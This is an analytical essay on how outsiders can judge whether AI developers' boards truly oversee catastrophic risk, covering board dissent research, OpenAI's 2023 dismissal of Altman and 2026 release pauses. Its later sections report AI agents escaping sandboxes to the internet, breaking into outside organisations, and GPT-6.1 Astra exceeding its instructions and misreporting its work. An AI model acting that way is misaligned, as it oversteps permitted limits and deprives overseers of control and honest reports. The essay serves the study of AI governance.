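A sign keeps its value if ceremonial boards have a reason not to copy it. For that, it has to cost a ceremonial board more than a genuine one, and the reward has to lie between the two costs:

cost to a genuine board < reward < cost to a ceremonial board

Suppose looking safe is worth $10 million to a company each time it releases a model, because customers trust the company more. A committee costs $1 million for either kind of board, so both kinds will have one.

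Compare that with a commitment to hold back any model that fails a test run by outsiders. Say that one model in ten fails and that holding it back costs $200 million. A genuine board would have held back nine out of ten of the failing models anyway, so the commitment adds a cost only for the tenth. Its expected cost per release is

0.1 × 0.1 × $200 million = $2 million

A ceremonial board would have released every failing model, so the commitment costs it

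0.1 × $200 million = $20 million

With a reward of $10 million, a genuine board gains by promising to act on the evidence, while a ceremonial board loses. The figures are invented, but the reason for the difference is general. The promise requires little change from directors who already intended to act.

High cost alone is not evidence of oversight. A famous director charges the same large fee whether or not the board oversees risk well, so hiring one mostly shows that the company is rich. The effort a document takes can also change. A 100-page safety report used to show that someone had spent weeks on it, but a language model can now draft one in minutes.

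The example also assumes that the company keeps its word. If outsiders cannot find out that a model failed the test, a ceremonial board can make the commitment, collect the reward and release the model anyway, giving up almost nothing. Outsiders therefore also need to be able to verify the sign.

Some commitments are easy for outsiders to verify. xAI said in its framework that it would share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results. Anyone could check that the card was missing. OpenAI's committee has the power to review a decision, but outsiders cannot see whether it ever uses that power.

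Legal penalties can discourage empty promises. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small deterrent if holding back a model would cost $200 million. Penalties also give companies a reason to promise less. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it replaced "would" with "may" in many of its commitments. Whatever xAI's reasons, a company that says only that it "may" invite outside testers is unlikely to violate its framework by not inviting them.

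Most of the indicators in company documents are weak when judged by how much effort or money they take and how well outsiders can verify them. A charter takes little effort to write, and outsiders can verify only that it exists. A count of meetings is not much better, because a ceremonial committee can meet monthly and approve everything. A risk officer's pay is more promising, since a company that intends to ignore its risk officer has less reason to pay for a good one, and banks must disclose the pay of their top executives. But Ellul and Yerramilli found that neither the officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board's oversight could fully account for their results. Now that they have published the measure, a bank could also improve its score by paying its risk officer well while still ignoring her.

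### What a missing structure shows

Oversight is still hard to do without committees and policies. Directors who have no regular time to discuss safety, and no rule about what managers must tell them, will hear about a danger only if a manager decides to mention it. If nearly every board that does real oversight has a certain committee or policy, then lacking it is strong evidence that a board does not, even if having it proves very little.

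Suppose that 99% of genuine boards and 85% of ceremonial ones have a safety committee. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a board is genuine would rise to about 54% on learning that it has a committee, a likelihood ratio of about 1.16. She would fall to about 6% on learning that it has none, a likelihood ratio of 1 to 15.

In Delaware's Blue Bell case, the lack of any board arrangement for overseeing food safety counted heavily against the directors. Having no arrangement at all is much stronger evidence of poor oversight than merely lacking a committee, because a small board might reasonably discuss safety as a full board instead.

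The evidence is strong only if the observer knows that the structure is missing. The nine companies that scored 10% or less for board committees may have them but not mention them in their frameworks. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in one version of its framework and replaced their names with "appropriate governance function" in the next. A reader can't tell whether the company abolished the councils or just stopped naming them.

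Suppose that only half of the boards with a committee mention it in their framework. The framework would then not mention a committee for 50.5% of genuine boards and 57.5% of ceremonial ones, a ratio of about 0.88. Its absence from the framework would lower an observer's probability that the board is genuine from 50% to only 47%, instead of 6%. She should ask the company whether the committee exists and who sits on it before counting the omission against the directors.

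## Disagreements that reach the board

When members of a board's safety committee disagree with management, it suggests that their oversight is genuine, because directors whose oversight is ceremonial have little to argue about. But even diligent directors rarely vote against management, and outsiders seldom hear about disagreements that end before a vote.

### How often boards vote against management

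The best evidence comes from *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011), which uses the minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover a year at each company and record what each person said in a total of 402 board and committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv classified all 2,459 issues that came up, of which 1,422 ended in a decision.

| What happened | Average across the 11 companies |
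|---|---|
| Directors rejected all or part of the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% of decisions |
| At least one director opposed the others or abstained | 3.3% of decisions |
| Managers offered directors more than one option | 1.0% of decisions |
| Directors asked for more information or an update | 8.0% of issues |
| Directors changed a proposal or took some other initiative | 8.1% of issues |

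The summary of the 2011 paper gives 3.3% as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive, but in the detailed results that figure is the share of votes that were not unanimous. The summary of the 2013 published version gives 2.5%.

If each decision independently has a 2.5% chance of producing a disagreement, ten in a row will pass without one about 78% of the time (0.975^10). Even at 3.3%, the figure is 71%. Directors rejected all or part of only 1% of proposals on business matters, and a model release is closer to a business matter than to a question about pay. At that rate, ten releases in a row would pass without disagreement 90% of the time.

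Even a long record without disagreement may be weak evidence that a board is ceremonial, because some good boards may settle everything before they vote. If every genuine board disagreed on 2.5% of decisions and ceremonial boards never did, 100 decisions without a disagreement would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.08, which would lower an observer's probability that a board is genuine from 50% to 7%. But the rate in Israel ranged from zero at one company to 7.9% at another. If half of genuine boards never vote against management and the other half do so on 5% of decisions, the ratio is about 0.5, and the probability should fall only to about 33%. A frontier developer would also need decades to make 100 major release decisions.

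Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach estimated that each extra director at a meeting made disagreement with the chief executive about 20% more likely, so we should expect fewer disagreements from a committee of two, like Anthropic's, than from a full board.

Some important decisions never come to a vote. When one Israeli company had to replace a major strategic partner, its chief executive chose the new one himself and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. OpenAI's safety committee could be in a similar position, because a release does not need its approval.

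We can learn more about a board from the information it requests than from its votes. The boards of two large companies each approved an expensive early-retirement plan proposed by the chief executive, so a list of votes would show no difference between them. One chief executive gave a single figure for the cost without explaining what it included, and his board approved the plan almost at once. The other gave detailed costs, but his directors also wanted to know which employees would qualify and which professions the company would hire from to replace them. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after they had the answers.

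These companies were unusual in that ministers chose the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expected directors with stronger financial incentives to be more active. But near-unanimity also occurs outside Israel. The Asia Business Daily's *Survey of Board Agendas at 100 Listed Affiliates of Top Conglomerates* found that only eight of 2,929 items at South Korean companies failed to pass as proposed. The newspaper took this as a sign that outside directors mostly legitimize what managers have decided. It may be right, but the two retirement plans show that we can't infer this from a high approval rate without evidence of what directors did before they voted.

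### Who dissents and what follows

Most countries do not make companies publish how each director voted, but China has required listed companies to do so since 2004, and to disclose the dissenters' names, the topic and the directors' opinions. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every case up to 2012 in which an independent director voted against a proposal or abstained. They found 859 such proposals at 609 meetings, or about 0.6% of all board meetings by their estimate. Only 5.9% of independent directors dissented at all, and those who did usually dissented alone.

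Jiang and colleagues studied who dissents by comparing directors who had voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies could not explain the results. The odds that a first-term director dissented were about 0.8 times those for a second-term director. Chinese independent directors can serve at most two terms, so only those in their first still need managers' goodwill to be reappointed. Directors also dissented less if they shared a home town, university or former employer with the head of the company. People who ran other companies were the least likely to dissent, and lawyers were the most likely.

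Directors with more press coverage or more seats on other boards dissented more often. Zhang, Liu and Zhong (2024), in *Network Centrality and Dissent Voting by Directors on Boards*, similarly found that directors who were well connected through shared board memberships dissented more often, although the effect was weaker for independent directors. When judging an AI developer's board, it is therefore worth asking which directors could lose their seats without much harm to themselves and which have long-standing ties to the chief executive.

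Most contested proposals (92%) still passed. Directors who dissented were more likely than their colleagues to leave the board before their term ended (10.7% versus 7.1%) and less likely to be reappointed (44.6% versus 55.6%).

It is less clear whether dissenters gain anything in return. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards over the next three years than fellow directors who had not dissented, but only the less well-known directors benefited. In *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, Du, Hou and colleagues (2018) studied directors' published critical opinions and concluded that the market for directors in China does not reward such criticism in the long run. They pointed out that controlling shareholders often decide who gets a seat and may prefer directors who don't make trouble.

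Dissent had larger effects outside the boardroom. Share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average around the announcement, and over the following year banks lent less to these companies than to similar ones. China's securities regulator almost always opened an investigation. Even directors who lost the vote had warned investors, lenders and officials that something might be wrong. That warning depends on the disclosure rule, because a director who abstains at a private meeting of an AI developer's board warns nobody outside the room.

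### What a unanimous vote can hide

Directors at two of the Israeli companies thought their chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One board made its chief executive prepare another with large cuts. At the other company, the chief executive said he regarded the directors' interference as close to a vote of no confidence, and they approved his budget. The minutes often show directors arguing against a proposal and then voting with the majority.

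Managers can also avoid a disagreement by dropping a proposal they expect the board to reject. Suppose that at each of two companies, managers come up with ten reckless proposals a year. The first company's directors would stop nine in ten of them. Its managers know this, so they drop nine and present one, and the board rejects an average of 0.9 a year. The second company's directors would stop only one in ten, so its managers present all ten and the board rejects an average of one. The two boards have almost the same record of disagreement, but the first prevents nearly ten reckless decisions a year and the second prevents one.

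Some indirect evidence suggests that managers behave this way. Jiang and colleagues found that first-term directors in China dissented less than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal, but not less when directors were compared across companies. They attribute this to managers bringing fewer bad proposals to directors who are ready to oppose them.

An evaluator could look for withdrawn proposals in drafts and emails. If a manager wrote that the safety committee would never accept a release without another week of tests, and the company then ran the tests, the committee deserves some credit even though it never met about it. The email is important evidence of the committee's influence because managers drop plans for many other reasons, such as cost or a competitor's launch.

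A lack of disagreement can also mean that bad news has stopped reaching the board. One Israeli chief executive, who was good at starting new projects but bad at running the company day to day, stopped giving the directors regular operating figures once the figures became bad enough. An outsider who counted disagreements might have thought relations between him and the board were improving.

After many months, the directors agreed among themselves that the chief executive should go, and some of them told him so. He found a job elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach report that four of the 11 companies replaced their chief executive or were doing so that year, and that the board had forced out at least two of the four without any public sign of it. An outsider can therefore miss even a board's strongest action.

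Directors can also vote yes and attach a reservation, which falls between open dissent and silence. Independent directors in China must publish opinions on certain transactions, and *Consentient Votes With Reservation* (2026) examines how the tone of those opinions affects investors' reactions when the directors have voted in favour. An AI developer's director might approve a release but write that the outside testers had only four days with the model. If the company records only the vote, nobody can later check whether the next testers got more time.

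### Dissent for show or out of self-interest

Open disagreement can also mislead, because a director may vote against a proposal mainly to protect herself. Among independent directors at Chinese companies that regulators had sanctioned, 43.9% received some penalty. Jiang and colleagues estimated that dissenting would reduce that chance to about 31%. A director who expects a proposal to pass anyway can therefore lower her risk by voting no, without trying to persuade the others. Lawyers may have dissented most because they best understood this protection.

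Disagreements may also concern matters that have little to do with the danger. As an example of a major initiative, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe a board that spent two meetings deciding which employees should get company cars and what kind. The directors' work changed the company's policy, but we can't infer from it that they were equally attentive to serious risks.

Managers who want their board to look independent could even stage a disagreement. They might propose releasing a model on Thursday, expecting the directors to insist on Monday, and then tell journalists that the safety committee had delayed a launch. Such a short delay does the company almost no harm, so even a ceremonial board can easily have a disagreement of this kind.

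Dissent in China was more common at companies with poor profits and at companies that were owed large sums by related businesses. Such debts can be a sign that the controlling shareholders are taking money out. On average, dissent pointed to real problems, but to judge a single dissent, an evaluator has to find out what the argument was about, and the two sides may describe it very differently.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

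Dismissing Sam Altman was a much stronger step for OpenAI's directors than voting against one of his proposals. At the time, they said little beyond accusing him of not being consistently candid. Several of the people involved gave fuller accounts under oath in spring 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said there was no single cause. Fortune (2026) reported that she described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. She also said two of his senior managers had come to the board with concerns about how he managed people and manipulated the board's processes, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

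Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The directors had also objected that management released ChatGPT without telling them.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had been thinking about such concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

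Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" that took him completely by surprise. He testified that the board gave him little justification except that he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman first said "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who briefly replaced Altman, agreed with parts of both accounts. She said he had told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her. But she had also wanted him to stay, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

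All of these witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had failed, Altman was defending his job and reputation, and Murati had founded a competing company. They were also describing the events two and a half years later, knowing how the dispute had ended. Sutskever's memo is better evidence of what the board had heard because he wrote it before the dismissal, though he was also a party to the conflict. Murati's criticism of Altman deserves some weight too, because she made it while saying she had opposed his removal.

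The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Altman may well have been surprised, and the directors may have explained themselves badly, even if their reasons were good.

The dismissal is strong evidence that these directors were willing to act, since very few ceremonial boards would remove a famous and successful chief executive. But Altman was back within days. McCauley and other directors heard reports that he and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

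McCauley had believed that OpenAI's structure would help it resist pressure from investors, according to Piedmont Exedra. The directors did have the legal right to dismiss Altman. What they lacked was a way to keep the company running if most of its staff would not accept the decision. To change what a company does, a board needs both the will to act and enough power to make its decision last:

chance of changing the outcome = chance that directors act × chance that their decision holds

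Suppose a board would act on 90% of serious warnings but could make only 20% of those decisions hold. It would change the outcome in 18% of cases. A more timid board that acts on half of the warnings, but makes 80% of its decisions hold, would change the outcome in 40%. OpenAI's directors in 2023 were probably closer to the first board.

Whether a decision holds also depends on what the directors decide. Employees who revolt over losing their chief executive might accept a two-week delay to a release. So Altman's return doesn't show that OpenAI's board would have been powerless to hold back a dangerous model. The directors removed Altman because they distrusted him, so the episode is also weaker evidence of whether they would have stopped a dangerous model that he had described honestly.

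The attempt to remove Altman may have affected later boards, however, because directors at any AI developer now know how it ended. Some may choose their disagreements more carefully, and others may avoid them. An outsider who sees no open conflict at OpenAI since 2023 can't tell whether Altman has become more candid with the directors or the directors have become more reluctant to challenge him.

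### What a useful record contains

Murati's request for a fuller justification suggests that more employees might have accepted the decision if the directors had been able to show them a dated list of specific false statements, though nobody can know this. Such a list would also have helped outsiders judge whether the directors were responding to evidence or taking sides in a personal feud.

China's disclosure rule is a reasonable starting point because it covers the votes, the dissenters' names, the topic and the directors' opinions. It doesn't require companies to record the evidence the directors saw or what later happened to the person who objected. A fuller entry for an AI developer might look like this (the example is invented):

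| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who raised the concern, and when | A test engineer, on 3 March, six days before the planned release |
| What evidence the directors saw | Her full results and the one-page summary that managers had made of them |
| What managers proposed | To release the model on 9 March and continue testing afterwards |
| What the directors decided, and why | To wait two weeks, by three votes to one, because engineers had tried only one of four known methods of attack |
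| What happened to the person who raised it | A year later she still runs the tests and has a more senior job |

Knowing who raised the concern and what managers had already proposed helps an evaluator credit the right people. The directors' reasons also matter, because directors can block a release for bad reasons, such as disliking the executive in charge.

The record should include concerns that the directors rejected. A board that rejected all twenty warnings it heard may have had good reasons each time, but an evaluator can check those reasons only if someone wrote them down. The record should also include reservations from directors who voted yes and proposals that managers withdrew after a director objected informally.

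Publishing the full record of disagreements could give directors and managers a strong reason to settle their differences in private, unrecorded conversations, because news of a dissent might lower the share price and bring in a regulator. The company could instead show it to an outside reviewer and publish only how many concerns reached the board and how many changed a decision.

A review can easily leave out what happened to the person who raised the concern, because finding out takes a year or more. But if she loses her job, other employees will notice, and the next warning may never reach the board. Jiang and colleagues could measure the penalty for dissent because they compared dissenters with others on the same boards. A developer could similarly compare employees who raise concerns with others of the same rank. But if only five employees have raised concerns, one departure is 20% of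 them, so the comparison will rarely settle whether the company punished anyone. The reviewer should therefore ask both the company and the people who left why they left.

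## Delayed, restricted and cancelled releases

A company that holds back a finished model gives up sales and may lose its place to a competitor. It gives up almost nothing by writing a committee charter, and a dissenting vote changes nothing if the proposal passes anyway. A delayed release therefore seems to be much stronger evidence that someone at the company will act on signs of danger, but an outsider still has to find out whether a director was responsible for the delay and whether danger was the real reason.

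American prosecutors have a similar problem. A company under investigation for bribery will usually point to its compliance programme, the rules, training and staff it uses to keep employees within the law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives prosecutors three general questions about such a programme: whether it is well designed, whether it has enough resources and power to function, and whether it works in practice. *Insights from the DOJ*, a summary by the consulting firm BRG, includes a more specific question about whether the company has stopped, changed or looked more closely at any particular deal because of compliance concerns.

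A policy document doesn't show a prosecutor that a company has ever held up a deal. The company has to name one, and the prosecutor can then check its date, its price and whether a salesman wanted it to go through. An AI developer could likewise name a release that its directors held up, and the engineers who were ready to launch would know whether the account was true.

The U.S. Department of Justice also wants prosecutors to assess a company's compliance programme both at the time of the offence and when they decide whether to bring charges. This helps them distinguish a company that was careful all along from one that became careful after it was caught. A training pause that follows a public breach is mainly evidence of how careful the company was at the later date.

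### What to ask about a delay

One stopped deal isn't enough to show that a board oversees risk well, since any large company can probably find one. An evaluator should first ask who made the decision. The board gets direct credit if managers wanted to launch and the directors refused, but not if engineers found a fault, their manager postponed the launch, and the directors then approved the delay.

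Anyone judging a board by the releases it held back also needs to know what evidence the directors acted on. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated hospital network in 12 of 50 attempts, and the directors delay its release. That decision is stronger evidence of good oversight if they released earlier models on time after one success in 50, because their decisions then varied with the danger.

Working out the cost takes some care. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5 million of profit a day. A three-week delay costs $105 million. If customers worth $1 million a day leave for a competitor and stay away for a year, that costs another $365 million. But the company may also save money by waiting:

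net cost of a delay = profit given up − losses the company avoids

If the model would have deleted customers' files and led to $600 million in refunds and lawsuits, the delay saves the company $130 million overall, so directors who cared only about profit would have ordered it too. A delay is therefore most informative when the model mainly endangers people who are neither customers nor shareholders, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack with the model's help.

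The condition for releasing a delayed model also matters. Someone can check whether outside testers have tried for two weeks and failed to get round its safeguards. If the condition is only that managers feel comfortable, they can end the delay whenever the commercial pressure becomes too strong.

The evaluator should also ask whether the delay would have happened anyway. Launches slip because of bugs, late data centres, chip shortages and competitors' announcements. A launch schedule from before anyone found the danger helps show this. If the launch was already planned for November, a company that announces in September that it has postponed the launch to November for safety has given up nothing.

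### The pauses and delays of 2026

Three large developers held back models or training in 2026, mostly after their own systems misbehaved. OpenAI's decisions all concerned its most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Decision | Who explained it | Evidence given | Cost | Condition for going ahead | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
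| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Altman and other managers | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra might be dangerous in cyberattacks | Two weeks of training for some models, longer for the largest run | Smaller runs that go well, and working safeguards | Public pressure after the breach |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | The company | An agent's escape to the internet | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards | Pressure after repeated incidents |
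| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The head of safety systems | Tests in which the model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | An October launch | Better behaviour from a later version | Customers might dislike such a model |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The company | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Sales to everyone outside a selected group | New safeguards against misuse | Too little computing power to serve everyone |
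| Anthropic pauses some training (August) | The company | Probably its models' break-ins at outside organisations | Several weeks for the riskier training | Better security and alignment | Public pressure after the break-ins |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Mark Zuckerberg | Safety and security concerns, in general terms | Unclear | Unclear | A useful argument against an industry-wide slowdown |

OpenAI's August pause is strongest in its evidence of risk and its conditions for resuming work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI found signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reports that on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security controls. For two weeks, it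 also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while staff trained models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked. This is a better condition for restarting than most, because the smaller runs could have gone badly. *Path to Astra*, an OpenAI post of September 2026, dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August. Judging that decision would require the results of the smaller runs and any pass mark the company had set for them.

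OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research. It also estimated that its new monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Both claims are self-reported, but a permanent 20% increase would be more convincing than a two-week pause because it would continue after press attention faded.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the August pause himself. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes his post, in which he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outrunning safety. He also told reporters that no single event had been decisive, and that researchers had observed varying degrees of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicted with what people intended.

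Even so, a pause a month after such a public breach is weak evidence about the board. ETV Bharat also relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said specialists in each kind of risk now report to its head of safety. The disagreement matters because a company can pause training for two weeks and still weaken the people who would call for the next pause.

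The September pause followed a smaller escape on the 20th, when an agent in training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts was already in force. If it applied to this alert, the directors should have asked why stopping the run took so long.

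OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Nobody outside the company could check whether OpenAI had met this condition, because it doesn't specify the safeguards or who has to be confident in them.

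OpenAI's actions during the pause are better evidence. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own restricted systems, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of agents that escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October. So the pause was more than a gesture, although we can't tell whether OpenAI would have extended it if the agents had found something worse.

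OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told both groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

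Treating the September escape as proof that OpenAI ended its August pause too early would be outcome bias, unless the evidence available in late August already pointed to the weakness. It would be fairer to ask whether anyone had tested that block on internet access before training restarted.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports Jain's explanation that a model which keeps going when a task becomes difficult may push past limits it should respect. OpenAI had wanted this persistence, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models.

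Mint, citing the Wall Street Journal's fuller account of the tests, reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. According to Beaumont, OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns behind the decision.

The evidence is therefore fairly specific, and the announcement came at a commercially bad time, one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He expects some people to dismiss the decision as a way to make the model sound powerful, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which would make it a strange advertisement.

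Other facts make OpenAI's loss smaller, since it gave up a launch but kept the technology. It had introduced two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that it promised others soon. OpenAI also planned to build later versions on the same base model, so it kept most of the work. A cheaper model of similar strength followed.

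Few customers would also want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did, so a company with no interest in preventing catastrophes might have held the model back too. The decision would be better evidence about the board's oversight of catastrophic risk if customers had wanted the model and it had endangered only outsiders.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, is a useful comparison. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. An evaluator would want both Astra models' scores on the same tests and the standard OpenAI applied to each. If GPT-6.1 did much worse, the decision followed the evidence. If the scores were close, something else probably changed between early and late September, perhaps the amount of public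 criticism.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, before the summer's incidents, which makes the decision more informative than a pause after a break-in. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to let them repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Most of the people this protected were neither Anthropic's customers nor its shareholders, so the company had less self-interest in restricting the model than OpenAI had in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

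The restriction could also have a commercial explanation. A company that lacks the computing power to serve everyone who wants an expensive model has to limit access, and it may choose limits that look responsible. Anthropic's records of its computing capacity in April would help show how much a shortage influenced the decision. Whatever the reason, the restriction is evidence about the company, and it is evidence about the board only if the directors helped decide who could use the model.

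Anthropic's pause in August 2026 is harder to separate from public pressure, because a month earlier the company had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a company post from August, describes how Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

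Meta's case is the weakest evidence of board oversight. Zuckerberg, its chief executive, mentioned in September that the company had delayed a model in its Muse family over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and Meta's voluntary delay was a convenient example. He also controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. Even if danger was the only reason for the delay, we would learn something about Zuckerberg's judgment from it but almost nothing about his board's.

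### What OpenAI's safety committee did

CBS News, Beaumont and Jackson report no role for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in their accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra, although the committee has the clearest power to stop a release. They describe a decision made by the company and explained by its head of safety systems.

OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* cites the company's training pauses and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. It describes the committee's role only in general terms, saying that the Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and the board's committee may oversee them. A reader can't tell whether the committee reviewed or oversaw any such decisions in September.

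Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, had already declined to answer a version of the Justice Department's question. O'Brien reported in November 2025 that Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. Kolter did say the committee could request a delay "until certain mitigations are met". Such a delay would do well on the test of conditions if the committee wrote down the mitigations beforehand.

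His answer, like the committee's silence about the Hugging Face breach, barely changes the odds. But confidentiality doesn't prevent the committee from publishing a count, because a count would reveal nothing about any product. It could disclose, for example, that in two years it had reviewed 14 releases, asked for changes to five and delayed two, one of them by more than a week. The committee would have to define in advance what counts as a delay, so that managers couldn't inflate the total with trivial ones.

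A few dated documents would mostly settle how much credit the committee deserves for the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. If managers proposed an October release in mid-September and the committee replied that the model exceeded its instructions too often, the committee deserves much of the credit. It deserves very little if the researchers took their results to Jain, managers cancelled the launch and the committee heard about it the following week. The committee may also have approved the release standard months earlier, and managers then applied it. In that case the directors did their part before anyone knew which model would fail.

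### Whether managers' caution counts for the board

If managers made all three of OpenAI's decisions, those decisions would seem to be little evidence about the board, and a small calculation supports this. Suppose a company's cautious managers would hold back 80% of dangerous models on their own. Genuine directors would stop 60% of the rest, and ceremonial directors would stop none. The company then holds back 92% of its dangerous models under a genuine board (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) and 80% under a ceremonial one, a likelihood ratio of only 1.15.

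If reckless managers would hold back only 10% on their own, the figures are 64% and 10%, a ratio of 6.4. A delay is therefore much better evidence about a company's directors when its managers badly wanted to launch.

The board's defenders can reasonably reply that the board may be the reason the managers are cautious. Directors choose the chief executive, influence his pay and approve the policies he works under. Managers also drop proposals that they expect the directors to reject. If a board has done its job well, its managers may be so careful that it never needs to overrule them. An evaluator who gives credit only for overruling would rate that board below one that appointed a reckless chief executive and then had to overrule him.

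The same calculation can include this effect. Suppose 70% of genuine boards have cautious managers, because they chose them, compared with 30% of ceremonial boards. Companies with genuine boards then hold back about 84% of their dangerous models, and those with ceremonial boards hold back 31%. The ratio rises to 2.7, even though the observer doesn't know who made the decision.

This reply needs evidence, or any board could claim credit for everything its managers did well. An evaluator might look for signs that the directors chose the chief executive partly for caution, cut his bonus because of a safety failure, or tightened a threshold before a model crossed it. Researchers inside the company, regulators and bad publicity can also make managers careful. The board's influence on managers' caution is particularly uncertain at OpenAI, because Altman had led the company for years before the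 committee existed, and most of the directors who tried to remove him in 2023 lost their seats.

### How far a delay should change the odds

Suppose that 60% of genuine boards and 20% of ceremonial ones delay a release when they have cause. A delay then triples the odds that the board is genuine, and an on-time release halves them. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that the board was genuine should move to 75% after a delay and to 33% after an on-time release.

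Both results assume that the directors had cause for delay, since either kind of board would release a harmless model on schedule. Usually the observer doesn't know whether they had cause. Suppose that one release in ten gives the directors cause for delay, and that 5% of the others are delayed for ordinary reasons under either kind of board. A company with a genuine board then delays 10.5% of its releases, and a company with a ceremonial board delays 6.5%. A delay has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, which raises her probability that the board is genuine from 50% to 62%. A release on time has a ratio of 0.96, which lowers it from 50% to 49%. She loses most of the information because she can't tell the dangerous models from the safe ones.

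She could recover much of it if companies published their safety test results whether or not they delayed the model. GPT-6 Astra shows how this might work. OpenAI announced in early September 2026 that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, so everyone knew some precaution was warranted. If OpenAI had launched the full model immediately, the 33% figure would have been the relevant one. But it had paused work on Astra in August, and Axios reported in September that it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. These steps count in the company's favour, though outsiders again don't know what the directors contributed.

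Counting delays can also be unfair to companies that find problems early. If engineers discover in March that a model helps people make a pathogen, and spend April fixing it, the model may still come out in June as planned. A company that runs the same test a week before launch will have to delay the release. Directors who insisted on the earlier test did better work, but an evaluator has to check the test dates to see this.

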